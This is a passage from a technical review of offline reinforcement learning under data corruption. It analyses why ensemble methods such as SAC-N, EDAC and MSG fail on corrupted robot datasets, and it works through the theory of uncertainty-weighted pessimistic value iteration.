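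That study did not test SAC-N. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) did, alongside EDAC and MSG, in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, using ten seeds and ten critics per method. Ten critics should be enough here, since An and colleagues needed five or fewer for SAC-N on medium-replay data and ten on HalfCheetah. The study by Ye, Yang and colleagues shares two authors with the one discussed above, so it is not an independent check.

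Ye and colleagues corrupted only rewards and next states, and they chose the corruption rate and scale separately for each task. They used the medium dataset for HalfCheetah and medium-replay for Walker2d and Hopper. They report raw returns. The expert's reference returns are about 12,135 on HalfCheetah, 4,592 on Walker2d and 3,234 on Hopper. In the table, a scale of 30 for random rewards means they range from −30 to 30, and a scale of 3 for adversarial rewards means they are multiplied by −3. The scale for next states is in standard deviations.

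| Robot | Attack | Rate | Scale | SAC-N | EDAC | MSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Random reward | 20% | 30 | 7,358 | 7,128 | 4,340 |
| HalfCheetah | Random next state | 20% | 2 | −66 | −12 | 213 |
| HalfCheetah | Adversarial reward | 20% | 3 | −56 | −127 | 243 |
| HalfCheetah | Adversarial next state | 30% | 1.2 | −247 | 374 | −87 |
| Walker2d | Random reward | 30% | 30 | −4 | −4 | 539 |
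| Walker2d | Random next state | 10% | 0.5 | −3 | −4 | 2,123 |
| Walker2d | Adversarial reward | 20% | 3 | 10 | 61 | 606 |
| Walker2d | Adversarial next state | 10% | 0.3 | −5 | −5 | 506 |
| Hopper | Random reward | 20% | 30 | 179 | 108 | 1,600 |
| Hopper | Random next state | 10% | 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 1,553 |
| Hopper | Adversarial reward | 10% | 5 | 112 | 29 | 651 |
| Hopper | Adversarial next state | 10% | 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 718 |

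SAC-N failed in eleven of the twelve settings. The exception was HalfCheetah with random rewards, where its return of 7,358 was the highest of any method in the study, though its lead over UWMSG was within noise. That return corresponds to a normalised score of 61.5, compared with 67.5 on clean data. SAC-N's overall average of 607 comes entirely from this setting, and its average across the other eleven is about −7.

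On Walker2d and Hopper, noise of at most half a standard deviation in a tenth of the next states was enough to ruin SAC-N and EDAC. (The Hopper results of both methods are identical for the two next-state attacks, down to the standard deviations, so one pair may be a copying error. EDAC's Hopper scores of 0.8 and 0.6 in the other study suggest that the true values are close to zero either way.)

The HalfCheetah exception may depend on how large the average recorded reward is relative to the noise. An agent that imitates the medium data on HalfCheetah earns about 5 per step. If every true reward were 5, replacing 20% of them with random numbers would give the recorded rewards an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 8, a ratio of 0.5. Multiplying 20% of them by −3 instead would give an average of 1 and the same standard deviation, a ratio of 0.125. SAC-N's normalised score was 61.5 with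 the random rewards and 1.8 with the multiplied ones.

The same ratio roughly fits EDAC's results in Yang and colleagues' experiments. When 30% of rewards have their sign reversed, the ratio is 0.44 whatever the size of the reward, and EDAC kept about two-thirds of its clean score on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and a fifth on Hopper. With random rewards, the ratio is 0.36 for a robot earning 5 per step but only 0.15 for one earning 2, as a mediocre Hopper agent might. With these rewards, EDAC kept 63% of its clean score on HalfCheetah, 5% on Walker2d and 3% on Hopper. The ratio is rough, was fitted after the fact and relies on assumed rewards, but it would explain why random rewards can do more harm than reversed ones.

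### Penalties that accumulate

SAC-N and EDAC put the minimum over all critics into every bootstrapped target. Let $p$ be the amount by which the minimum lies below the ensemble mean at the next action, and suppose for simplicity that $p$ is the same everywhere. The value of a recorded action then falls by some amount $d$. Its target contains the new penalty $p$ and also the reduction $d$ that the next action's value has already suffered, both discounted once:

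$$d = \gamma\,(p + d), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \frac{\gamma\,p}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the reduction is $99p$, which gives the earlier figure of 152 for ten critics with a disagreement of 1. If corruption raises the disagreement to 3, the reduction grows to about 457. An expert's reward in Hopper is about 3.2 per step, and the discounted value of receiving it forever is 323. The corresponding values are 459 for Walker2d and about 1,210 for HalfCheetah. A disagreement of 3 would therefore cancel all the value of expert behaviour in Hopper and nearly all of it in Walker2d.

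The arithmetic is exact, but neither study measured $p$ across the dataset, and a real penalty would vary. In Ghasemipour and colleagues' theorem on shared targets, a constant penalty corresponds to a matrix $C$ whose rows each sum to 1. Negative entries in $C$ can shrink the total, so $99p$ is an illustration of the effect's scale, not a prediction.

Corrupted next states probably raise the critics' disagreement substantially. In an uncorrupted dataset, nearly every next state is also the starting state of the following transition, so the critics have trained on it. Random noise shifts each joint angle and speed independently, which often produces a body position the robot never took. The critics have to extrapolate there, and so does the policy that picks the next action. A minority of false records can therefore lower values throughout the dataset. In an invented example where the disagreement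 is 10 at the 30% of next states that are false and 1 elsewhere, the average penalty would be 5.7 and the values would settle about 564 lower.

Lowering the value of every action by the same amount would not change which action the policy prefers, but it does matter in tasks where an episode can end early. When Hopper or Walker2d falls, the episode ends, and the last target contains only the reward, with no penalty. If the critics estimate the value of staying upright at 323 − 457 = −134, falling immediately looks better. EDAC's Hopper return of 6 under next-state corruption is consistent with an agent that falls within a few steps. This is an inference from the formula, and it cannot explain the failures on HalfCheetah, where episodes do not end early.

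Values can also fall without limit. Suppose the disagreement grows with the reduction $d$, so that the penalty is $p_0 + kd$ instead of a constant. Then $d = \gamma(p_0 + kd + d)$, which has a finite positive solution only if $k$ is below $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, or about 0.0101. With ten critics, $k$ reaches that bound when the disagreement grows by 0.66% of the reduction.

### The experiment with IQL's two critics

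Yang and colleagues observed such a fall, though in IQL. The standard implementation of IQL trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates for the state value and the policy's imitation weights. They compared it with a single-critic version on Hopper and Walker2d. The two-critic version did notably better under most kinds of corruption but worse when the next states were corrupted. On Hopper with corrupted next states, its average value estimate fell steeply below zero, while the single critic learned more stable values and scored higher.

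They attribute the fall to extreme targets, which false next states make much more common (a "heavy-tailed" distribution). They say the minimum keeps lowering the estimates when targets are distributed this way. The Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors, reduced the damage.

The same paper's settings for its own method, Robust IQL (RIQL), support this conclusion. RIQL replaces the minimum of the critics' estimates with an adjustable quantile of three or five critics. For most attacks the best quantile was 0.1 or 0.25, which is pessimistic, but for false next states on Hopper it was 0.5, the median, which applies no pessimism on average. The paper recommends a less pessimistic quantile whenever only the next states are false.

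Nobody ran the two-critic comparison on EDAC in these studies, so the link to EDAC is an inference, though a plausible one. An and colleagues used 50 critics for EDAC on Hopper, and for the same disagreement among critics, the minimum of 50 lies four times as far below the mean as the minimum of two. EDAC also takes its minimum at actions the policy chooses, where critics disagree more than at recorded actions. However, EDAC's gradient term and different policy step could change how the values behave.

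Ye and colleagues observed that the returns of EDAC and SAC-N sometimes rose at first and then collapsed, which fits the idea that the damage accumulates slowly. They suggest that corruption needs time to spread through repeated bootstrapping. Yang and colleagues explain drops in their own curves similarly, but neither group tested the explanation. Stopping training before the collapse would be hard, because a truly offline learner has no simulator in which to measure returns and find the peak.

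### MSG fails without the minimum

The accumulating effect of the minimum cannot be the whole cause, because MSG also fails, and it gives each critic a separate target that doesn't use a minimum. In Yang and colleagues' tests with adversarial next-state corruption, MSG scored −1.5 on HalfCheetah, 0.1 on Walker2d and 0.6 on Hopper.

Shared targets may still be part of the cause. In Ye and colleagues' results, MSG did better than both SAC-N and EDAC in ten of the twelve settings, and by a wide margin on Walker2d and Hopper. It did so on Walker2d even though the adversarial next states there were computed against MSG's own critics. In the other study, MSG also beat EDAC under random next-state corruption on all three robots, though its scores were poor. These comparisons are not controlled, because MSG also has a different policy objective, and Ye and colleagues chose its degree of pessimism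 separately for each task. A better test would change only the targets within MSG, as Ghasemipour and colleagues did on uncorrupted maze data.

MSG has its own form of accumulation. Each critic's target contains that critic's own error at the next action, so errors build up along the chain before the policy step measures the disagreement. If each critic's error were constant from step to step, with standard deviation $\sigma$ across the ensemble, the disagreement at a recorded action would reach $99\sigma$. If the errors were independent at each step, they would partly cancel, and the disagreement would be about $7\sigma$:

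$$\frac{\gamma\,\sigma}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} = \frac{0.99\,\sigma}{\sqrt{0.0199}} \approx 7\sigma.$$

MSG then subtracts a multiple of this disagreement when it chooses an action. With a multiple of four, the lower of the two values Ye and colleagues used, the total penalty would be about $28\sigma$ for independent errors and $396\sigma$ for constant ones. SAC-N with ten critics subtracts about $152\sigma$ in its targets, so moving the pessimism out of the targets does not necessarily reduce it.

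Bootstrapping can also do harm without pessimism. If false next states shifted the average target by 1 in the same direction everywhere, the values would eventually shift by 100, with or without an ensemble. The results for methods that don't bootstrap support this. The Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from a sequence of earlier states, actions and rewards, scored 33.7, 54.5 and 65.2 on the three robots under random state corruption, where EDAC scored about zero. It doesn't store next states separately, so state corruption and next-state corruption are the same for it. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) and IQL, which both bootstrap, scored 0.8 and 1.3 on Hopper under random next-state corruption.

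### Maximising a critic or copying the records

All three ensemble methods train the policy to maximise a value estimate, so it moves towards any action whose value the critics overestimate. IQL's weighted imitation only copies recorded actions, which should limit the damage from a bad critic.

Yang and colleagues tested this by changing parts of IQL. They corrupted all four elements of the Hopper and Walker2d data at a rate of 0.1, which affects about a third of the transitions, and compared four versions:

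| Version | How it learns values | How it trains the policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IQL | Asymmetric loss, $\tau = 0.7$ | Weighted imitation | Best of the four |
| IQL with a symmetric loss | $\tau = 0.5$ | Weighted imitation | Worse than standard IQL |
| IQL without a state value | Ordinary target, using the policy's own next action | Weighted imitation | Worse than standard IQL |
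| IQL with a maximising policy | Asymmetric loss | Maximise the critic | Close to zero, far below behaviour cloning |

The version of IQL without a state value evaluates the policy's own actions in its targets, much as EDAC does, yet its performance still held up far better than with a maximising policy. Yang and colleagues conclude that IQL's robustness comes more from the imitation step than from the way it learns values.

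However, the experiment has no control on clean data, where the maximising version might also fail because it lacks a large ensemble or another strong defence against unfamiliar actions. Ordinary SAC with two critics, which also maximises its estimates, failed on the clean medium-replay data for both robots. The drop to zero in the ablation may reflect the usual difficulty of offline learning rather than the corruption. The ablation shows that IQL's values are no use to a maximising policy on corrupted data, but not how much of EDAC's loss comes from maximisation.

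CQL's results also complicate the explanation. Its policy maximises a critic too, yet with random rewards it scored 69.4 on Walker2d and 70.8 on Hopper, where EDAC scored 4.3 and 2.6. CQL lowers the values of actions missing from the dataset, whether or not critics disagree about them. A policy that maximises a critic can apparently still score well with random rewards if the method doesn't rely on disagreement to penalise those actions.

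There is some theory for the imitation step. Yang and colleagues bound the difference in value between the policy that IQL learns from clean data and the one that it learns from corrupted data. Apart from ordinary imitation errors, the bound is

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $M$ measures how well the data covers the policies that IQL imitates, $N$ is the number of transitions, and $\zeta$ is the cumulative corruption. False rewards and next states add to $\zeta$ in proportion to how far they shift the correct targets. False states and actions add only the logarithm of how far they change the apparent probabilities of actions. If $\zeta$ grows more slowly than the dataset, the corruption term shrinks to zero.

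But the proof assumes that IQL has already found the optimal value function, so it covers the policy step but not the bootstrapping that false next states disrupt. The bound is also very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its leading factor is 20,000 times the maximum reward, while no two policies can differ in value by more than 200 times that reward. The bound is useful only if $M\zeta/N$ is below 0.0001, far less corruption than the experiments use.

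Weighted imitation does not fully protect a method either. IQL lost 31.2% of its score under random corruption and 46.0% under adversarial corruption. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* reports that both IQL and RIQL still lose a lot when the states, or several elements at once, are corrupted. It offers another hypothesis, that corruption leads training to "sharp" solutions, where a small change in the network's weights greatly increases the loss. An optimiser designed to find flatter solutions improved both methods, which is consistent with the hypothesis, but the tests did not include the ensemble methods.

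### False records look familiar

The ensemble methods' pessimism protects against actions that are missing from the data, but nothing in their design checks whether the recorded data is true. An and colleagues saw the critics' agreement about recorded actions as an advantage because it would keep the policy close to the dataset. Chenreddy and Delage still describe taking the minimum across critics as a way to stop overestimates of unfamiliar actions from spreading.

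An ensemble is also poorly suited to finding false records, because its critics differ only in their random starting weights. They train on the same dataset, so a false reward shifts all their estimates in the same direction. Suppose an action is worth 3, but its only record shows a reward of 28. If ten critics fit that record closely, their mean is near 28 and their disagreement is near zero. The minimum and MSG's lower bound are then also near 28, so the action gets a high value with almost no penalty. A truthful record of a slightly unusual action, on which the critics' estimates vary by a few points, receives a larger penalty.

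The example is an extreme case, and the size of the effect in practice depends on how closely the networks fit individual records. Yang and colleagues measured somewhat larger penalties on attacked records than on clean ones, so the critics do not agree completely on the attacked records. The mismatch between the threat and the defence follows from the design of the methods, but how much of the measured losses it causes is unknown.

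### Why corrupted actions do less harm

EDAC scores highly when actions are corrupted, even though a false action is as much an error as a false state. This may be partly because of where each element of the data enters the training of SAC-N, EDAC and MSG.

| False element | Input to the critic | Bootstrapped target | Policy step |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Yes | No | Yes |
| Action | Yes | No | No |
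| Reward | No | Yes | No |
| Next state | No | Yes | No |

A corrupted action affects only the critic's input, because the next action in the target comes from the policy and the policy update doesn't use recorded actions. The critic therefore learns a correct outcome for a slightly wrong action, and no corrupted value goes directly into a target. A corrupted state has a wider effect because the policy also trains on it.

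In imitation methods, by contrast, the policy copies the recorded action directly. The scores are consistent with this difference. With random noise in the actions, EDAC averaged 77.1 over the three robots and IQL 63.3, although IQL scored far higher than EDAC when any other element was corrupted. Behaviour cloning had its worst results with adversarial actions, scoring 14.0, 5.4 and 15.5. No experiment has isolated this effect, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

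The amount of noise may also matter, because Hopper's state has eleven dimensions while its action has only three, one for each torque. Uniform noise of up to one standard deviation in each dimension moves the state by about 1.9 standard deviations in total and the action by about 1.0. The action noise is also centred on the true action, so a smooth critic would blur the values of neighbouring actions without changing their order much. This should do little harm on medium-replay data, which contains many different actions for similar states.

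On the medium-expert datasets, EDAC scored 45.4 on HalfCheetah, 48.4 on Walker2d and 23.5 on Hopper with the same random noise in the actions, while An and colleagues reported more than 106 on all three with clean data. The medium-expert datasets contain a narrower range of behaviour, so EDAC has fewer accurate records of nearby actions to correct the corrupted ones. With twice the noise scale on medium-replay data, EDAC still scored 77.5 on Walker2d but fell from 100.8 to 31.9 on Hopper.

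An adversary can do more damage than random corruption with changes of the same size, because the errors it introduces do not cancel out. The altered dataset pairs bad actions with the results of better ones, and EDAC's scores fell to 32.7, 41.9 and 25.7. When the changes were twice as large, EDAC scored 9.2 on Walker2d and 23.3 on Hopper.

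## The theory of weighting transitions by uncertainty

SAC-N, EDAC and MSG use uncertainty to lower the values of actions, but they give every recorded transition equal weight when they fit their critics. Ye and colleagues also use uncertainty in the fit, giving a transition less weight if the dataset contains few others with a similar state and action. The idea comes from *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022). Bandits are simpler problems in which every action brings an immediate reward and there is no next state to plan for. Ye and colleagues extended the idea to offline reinforcement learning and proved a limit on how much corruption can worsen the learned policy. Their experiments use UWMSG, a neural-network approximation of the method in the proofs.

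(Some letters change meaning here. $N$ is no longer the number of critics, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are not the settings of MSG.)

### How false labels enter a least-squares fit

The argument is easiest to follow with episodes of one step, where the target is just the recorded reward. Write $z_i$ for the state and action of transition $i$ and $y_i$ for its label:

$$y_i = \bar f(z_i) + \zeta_i + \epsilon_i$$

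Here $\bar f$ is the true value function, $\epsilon_i$ is ordinary noise that averages zero, and $\zeta_i$ is whatever the adversary added. The cumulative corruption is $\zeta = \sum_i|\zeta_i|$. The learner has a class of candidate functions with values between 0 and 1, and picks the one, $\hat f$, with the smallest total squared error. Expanding the squares gives an exact identity for the distance between the fitted function and the true one:

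$$\sum_i(\hat f-\bar f)^2 = \underbrace{\sum_i\big[(\hat f-y_i)^2-(\bar f-y_i)^2\big]}_{\text{fit}} + \underbrace{2\sum_i(\hat f-\bar f)\,\epsilon_i}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{2\sum_i(\hat f-\bar f)\,\zeta_i}_{\text{corruption}}$$

All the functions are evaluated at $z_i$. The fit term is never positive, because $\hat f$ has the smallest squared error of all the candidates, including $\bar f$. The positive and negative errors in the noise mostly cancel, so the noise term is at most of order $\ln N$. Here $N$ is the covering number, roughly the number of candidates that remain after merging nearly identical ones.

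An adversary can choose errors that do not cancel. All that the basic argument offers is that $\hat f$ and $\bar f$ differ by at most 1 anywhere, so the corruption term is at most $2\zeta$. The square root of the whole sum is the confidence radius, which tells the learner how far the truth may lie from the fit. It is therefore of order

$$\sqrt{\zeta+\ln N}.$$

If the adversary corrupts a fixed share of the data, $\zeta$ and the square of the radius both grow in proportion to the size of the dataset. A pessimistic learner subtracts an amount proportional to the radius from every value, so it becomes more cautious as the dataset grows.

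### Weights that limit each transition's influence

The bound of $2\zeta$ assumes that the fit could be completely wrong at every corrupted transition. Usually it can't be, because other transitions with similar states and actions hold it in place. Ye and colleagues measure how firmly they do so with a ratio:

$$U_i = \sup_{f,f'}\frac{|f(z_i)-f'(z_i)|}{\sqrt{\lambda+\sum_j (f(z_j)-f'(z_j))^2/\sigma_j^2}}$$

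The supremum is over all pairs of candidate functions. The numerator is the gap between their predictions at $z_i$, and the denominator is their gap over the whole training set, plus a small constant $\lambda$ that prevents division by zero. The uncertainty $U_i$ is large if two functions nearly agree on the training set but differ at $z_i$.

The learner then minimises a weighted squared error, $\sum_i(f(z_i)-y_i)^2/\sigma_i^2$, with

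$$\sigma_i^2 = \max\!\left(1,\;\frac{U_i}{\alpha}\right).$$

A transition with uncertainty below the threshold $\alpha$ has a weight of 1. Above the threshold, the weight $1/\sigma_i^2$ is inversely proportional to the uncertainty.

The choice pays off in the corruption term. Let $L$ be the weighted version of the sum in the identity above, $\sum_i(\hat f-\bar f)^2/\sigma_i^2$. By the definition of $U_i$, the error at $z_i$ is at most $U_i\sqrt{\lambda+L}$, and dividing by $\sigma_i^2$ replaces $U_i$ with at most $\alpha$. So

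$$\sum_i\frac{|\hat f-\bar f|\,|\zeta_i|}{\sigma_i^2}\;\le\;\alpha\,\zeta\,\sqrt{\lambda+L}.$$

Up to constants, $L$ is then at most $\ln N+\alpha\zeta\sqrt L$. Solving this quadratic inequality for $\sqrt L$ gives a confidence radius of order

$$\alpha\zeta+\sqrt{\ln N}.$$

With $\ln N=4$ and $\zeta=2{,}000$, the radius is about 45 without weights and 4 with $\alpha=0.001$, ignoring constants. A smaller $\alpha$ would bring the radius close to 2, but only by reducing the weights further, and a dataset with lower weights determines the values less precisely. The best $\alpha$ balances these two effects.

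In a linear problem, each state and action has a feature vector $\phi(z)$ with $d$ entries, and every candidate function is a weighted sum of those entries. The uncertainty is then at most

$$\sqrt{\phi(z_i)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(z_i)},\qquad \Lambda=\sum_j\frac{\phi(z_j)\phi(z_j)^\top}{\sigma_j^2},$$

and under mild conditions it nearly equals this expression. One divided by its square is the effective number of transitions in the direction of $\phi(z_i)$. A direction with 100 fully weighted transitions has an uncertainty of 0.1.

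### Computing the weights

The definition is circular, since each weight depends on an uncertainty that depends on all the weights. Ye and colleagues therefore set every $\sigma_i^2$ to 1, compute the uncertainties, update every $\sigma_i^2$, and repeat until no $\sigma_i^2$ has more than doubled in the latest round.

Lower weights shrink the denominator of $U_i$, so uncertainties can only rise from one round to the next. Since no $\sigma_i^2$ can exceed the larger of 1 and $1/(\alpha\sqrt\lambda)$, the process must converge. Stopping early leaves each $\sigma_i^2$ within a factor of two of the value the formula gives, which only doubles the corruption term.

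Suppose that 990 transitions have unit feature vectors in one direction and 10 have unit feature vectors at right angles to it, with $\alpha=0.1$ and a negligible $\lambda$. In the common direction, the uncertainty is $1/\sqrt{990}\approx0.03$, well below the threshold, so $\sigma^2$ stays at 1. The values for the rare direction change as follows.

| Round | Effective transitions | Uncertainty | New $\sigma^2$ | Growth |
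|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 1 | – |
| 1 | 10 | 0.316 | 3.16 | 3.16 times |
| 2 | 3.16 | 0.562 | 5.62 | 1.78 times |

The algorithm stops after round 2 because 1.78 is below 2. The ten rare transitions now count as 1.78 transitions in total. Further rounds would have moved $\sigma^2$ towards 10, at which point the ten transitions would count as one. With this $\alpha$, any direction with at least 100 transitions keeps its full weight, since $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$.

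### What the weights cannot see

The algorithm computes the weights from the states, the actions, the function class and $\alpha$, without using the labels, so a weight cannot depend on whether a label is wrong. If 300 of the 990 common labels were false and all ten rare ones were true, the false labels would still count in full and each rare label would have a weight of 0.18.

The method limits the damage that errors can do without detecting the errors. In the common direction, about 300 labels must each be wrong by 1 to shift the average label by 0.3, while in the rare direction three are enough. The weights reduce the adversary's influence where a few corrupted labels can shift the average substantially. Uncertainty may also be higher on corrupted transitions, but that is an empirical question and the proof does not depend on it.

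The weights may also leave the estimates unchanged. In a tabular setting, each state-action pair has its own value and shares no features with other pairs, so all copies of a pair get the same weight and their weighted average equals the ordinary average. If three of the ten rare labels are false, the estimate shifts by 0.3 with or without the weights.

What improves in a table is the confidence bound. Make the dataset a thousand times larger, with 990,000 transitions for the common pair and 10,000 for the rare one, and keep $\zeta=2{,}000$, $\ln N=4$ and $\alpha=0.001$. The penalty for a pair is the confidence radius times the pair's uncertainty. Ignoring constants and letting the weights converge fully, the results are:

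| | Common pair | Rare pair |
|---|---|---|
| Largest shift that corruption could cause | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| Penalty without weights | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| Penalty with weights | 0.004 | 0.4 |

Without weights, the penalty on the common pair is over twenty times the largest possible shift. With weights, each pair's penalty is twice its largest possible shift, so the learner can rely on the common pair while staying cautious about the rare one. A learner that only uses a table doesn't need this method, because it could divide $\zeta$ by the number of copies of each pair and subtract the result.

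When transitions share features, the weights also change the estimates. Suppose that 101 transitions share a single feature, which equals 0.1 in a hundred of them and 1 in the last, and that $\alpha$ is 0.1. In an unweighted fit, an error of 1 in the last transition's label shifts the feature's coefficient by 0.5, while the same error in any other label shifts it by 0.05. The iteration ends with $\sigma^2=9.36$ for the last transition, and the two shifts become 0.097 and 0.090. The weights even out the influence of the transitions but make the fit more sensitive to errors in the ordinary ones.

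### From one step to many

For episodes of $H$ steps, Ye and colleagues add the weights to an existing method called pessimistic value iteration (PEVI). The result, corruption-robust PEVI or CR-PEVI, works backwards from the last step. At each step $h$ it does the following:

1. Compute the weights for the $n$ transitions recorded at that step, one from each episode.
2. Fit $\hat f^h$ by weighted least squares to the recorded reward plus the pessimistic value of the recorded next state.
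3. Find the confidence radius $\beta^h$, of order $\alpha\zeta^h+\sqrt{\ln N}$, where $\zeta^h$ is the corruption at that step. Keep every function within that distance of the fit.
4. For each state and action, compute a bonus $b^h$, which is the same ratio as the uncertainty but taken over the functions that remain.
5. Subtract $\beta^h b^h$ from the fitted value, replace any negative result with zero, and choose the action with the highest value.

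The term "bonus" comes from online learning, where algorithms add this quantity to encourage exploration, but here it is a penalty. The penalty accumulates through the targets, as in SAC-N, but the proof accounts for this and the number of steps is finite.

When next states are false, $\zeta$ is the total shift in the correct targets over all episodes and steps, much as in the bound for IQL. A false next state therefore adds nothing to $\zeta$ if it has the same value as the true one. Each shift is small because the total reward per episode lies between 0 and 1.

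Suppose the confidence sets contain the true targets. The pessimistic values then never exceed the correct ones, so an unfamiliar action cannot look better than it is. The learner can still lose by underestimating good actions, and that loss is at most

$$2\sum_{h=1}^H\beta^h\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_*}\big[b^h\big],$$

where the average runs over the states and actions that the optimal policy $\pi_*$ visits. Data about other behaviour matters only in so far as it helps to estimate those values.

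### The guarantee

The proof turns this sum into an expression in $\alpha$. Let $K$ be the coverage coefficient, which is large when the optimal policy visits places where the weighted dataset is thin. Up to constants and logarithms, the loss is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{n}}\Big(\alpha\zeta+H\sqrt{\ln N}\Big)+\frac{K}{n}\Big(\zeta+\frac{H\sqrt{\ln N}}{\alpha}\Big).$$

A large $\alpha$ lets corruption into the first bracket, while a small one inflates the last term because the weights have thrown away too much data. Setting $\alpha=H\sqrt{\ln N}/\zeta$ balances them and leaves

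$$H\sqrt{\frac{K\ln N}{n}}+\frac{K\zeta}{n}.$$

The first term is the error of learning from clean data, and the second is the error added by corruption. Because the terms are added instead of multiplied, a small amount of corruption increases the loss only slightly. If $\zeta$ grows no faster than $\sqrt n$, the loss is of the same order as with clean data, and if $\zeta$ grows more slowly than $n$, the loss shrinks to zero as the dataset grows.

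In a linear problem with well-spread data, $K$ is of order $d$ and the corruption term becomes $d\zeta/n$. This gives little information at the corruption rates used in the experiments. Suppose that 30% of the rewards are each wrong by $1/H$, the average reward per step in an episode with a total of 1. Then $\zeta/n$ is 0.3 however large the dataset is. Ignoring constants, the corruption term exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, once there are four features, and Hopper's state and action together have fourteen dimensions.

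No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Ye and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order, $d\zeta/n$ in linear problems, by adapting a construction from *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021). Two environments are identical except that in one, the rarest state-action pair has the highest reward. The adversary changes every reward for that pair in the dataset to zero. The learner then cannot tell the environments apart, so whatever it does will be wrong in one of them. With $d$ pairs, the rarest makes up at most $1/d$ of the data, so concentrating a given amount of corruption there has $d$ times the effect of spreading it evenly.

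### Comparison with the earlier rate

Zhang and colleagues let the adversary replace a share $\epsilon$ of the transitions with anything, including false states and actions. For data that covers only what a good policy would do, they proved a bound on the loss that grows with $\sqrt\epsilon$. Ye and colleagues write this bound as $d\sqrt{\zeta/n}$ in their notation and present $d\zeta/n$ as the improvement. At $\zeta/n=0.01$, the older bound is $0.1d$ and the newer is $0.01d$.

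The improvement is smaller than it looks because the two results assume different coverage. When the data covers every direction, Zhang and colleagues also obtain a loss linear in $\epsilon$, using a robust form of regression without pessimism or weights. *Corruption-Robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) attributes the square root to weaker coverage and notes that the known linear lower bounds hold under uniform coverage. Ye and colleagues obtain their explicit rate under a similarly strong coverage assumption.

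The square root comes from the penalty that Zhang and colleagues use. In a table with steps of value 1, this penalty is about $\sqrt{\epsilon/\nu}$ for a pair that makes up a share $\nu$ of the data, where $\epsilon$ is the corruption rate. An alternative from online learning gives $\epsilon/\nu$. For a pair with 1% of the data and a corruption rate of 0.1%, the first penalty is 0.32 and the alternative is 0.1. But in a simulation with a million data points and three features, the alternative grew rapidly as one direction became rare, while the penalty from Zhang and colleagues stayed moderate.

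In the tabular setting, uncertainty weights can combine the advantages of both. The weights cancel out of the coverage coefficient, which reduces to $n$ divided by the number of times the dataset contains the state-action pair that the optimal policy visits. The linear rate then holds without coverage of any other pair. With shared features, the weights do not cancel in general, and Ye and colleagues need the stronger assumption to remove them.

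### Testing the assumptions

**The theory assumes that the learner knows $\zeta$**, the amount of corruption, because both $\alpha$ and the confidence radius depend on it. In practice, this amount is rarely known. Zhang and colleagues prove that without full coverage, a learner that doesn't know it can't be guaranteed to do well on both clean and corrupted data. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 records of two actions. The first action appears 100 times, always with a reward of 1, and the second appears 900 times, with an average reward of 0.5. If the data is clean, the first action is better. But the same data could arise if the first action's true reward were always 0 and an adversary had changed all 100 of its recorded rewards. A learner that succeeds on clean data must choose the first action, and in the corrupted case its reward is then 0.5 lower than the second action's average. More data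 in the same proportions doesn't help, but an online learner could distinguish the two cases by trying the first action a few times.

Ye et al. tune $\alpha$ in their experiments, but also suggest making it proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, a choice supported by theory for the online setting. He et al. show that an online learner can assume a corruption level of $\sqrt K$ over $K$ rounds without increasing the order of its error, as long as the true level is no higher. They also prove that when the true level exceeds $\sqrt K$, any algorithm that is near-optimal on clean data can fail completely. For 1,000 episodes, $\sqrt n$ is about 32, while the example with 30% of rewards false had $\zeta=0.3n=300$.

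In linear problems with full coverage, the method of Zhang and colleagues does not require the corruption level $\epsilon$. For general function classes, Ye and colleagues list unknown corruption as an open problem.

To get the final rate, Ye and colleagues assume that the dataset is well explored, meaning that any two candidate functions that differ somewhere also differ noticeably on the data. Formally, the average squared gap between them over the dataset is at least a constant $C$ times the largest squared gap anywhere. The corruption term is then $\zeta/(nC)$. In linear problems, $C$ can be at most of order $1/d$. If the example with 990 and 10 transitions is treated as a table, $C$ is 0.01, the rare pair's share of the data. Three false labels then give a corruption term of 3/(1,000 × 0.01) = 0.3, which equals the shift they can cause in the rare pair's average.

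This assumption removes much of what makes offline learning hard. If the dataset lacks some action entirely and the function class can assign it any value, $C$ is zero and the bound is infinite. Robot data with continuous torques, especially narrow data from an expert, is unlikely to come close to meeting the assumption. The first form of the theorem, with $K$, still applies, but $K$ depends on the weights, and computing it requires knowing the optimal policy.

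The proof also implies that if the data is well explored and $\zeta$ is at most $H\sqrt{nC\ln N}$, every weight equals 1. The fit is then ordinary least squares, and only the analysis of the confidence radius differs from the unweighted case. The theory therefore supports using the standard method in this regime.

The proof assumes that only rewards and next states are corrupted, not recorded states or actions. Its guarantee therefore doesn't cover corrupted states, which reduced EDAC's score to near zero on most robots. Including them would be awkward because they would corrupt the inputs from which the algorithm computes its weights and penalties, though Zhang and colleagues do allow them.

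The theory also assumes that the adversary corrupts the data during collection, so the rest of the episode continues from the corrupted next state. The experiments instead corrupt the dataset after collection.

The theory assumes Bellman completeness, meaning that for any possible value function at the next step, the correct target belongs to the class of candidate functions. This is hard to check for a neural network. The theory also assumes that the supremum can be computed, but no one can search all pairs of networks for the largest ratio. In the linear case with normal noise, Ye and colleagues show that the variance of the fitted values equals the square of the linear uncertainty, so they substitute ensemble disagreement in UWMSG. The equality applies to a single round with all weights equal to 1.

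### From linear bandits to learned models

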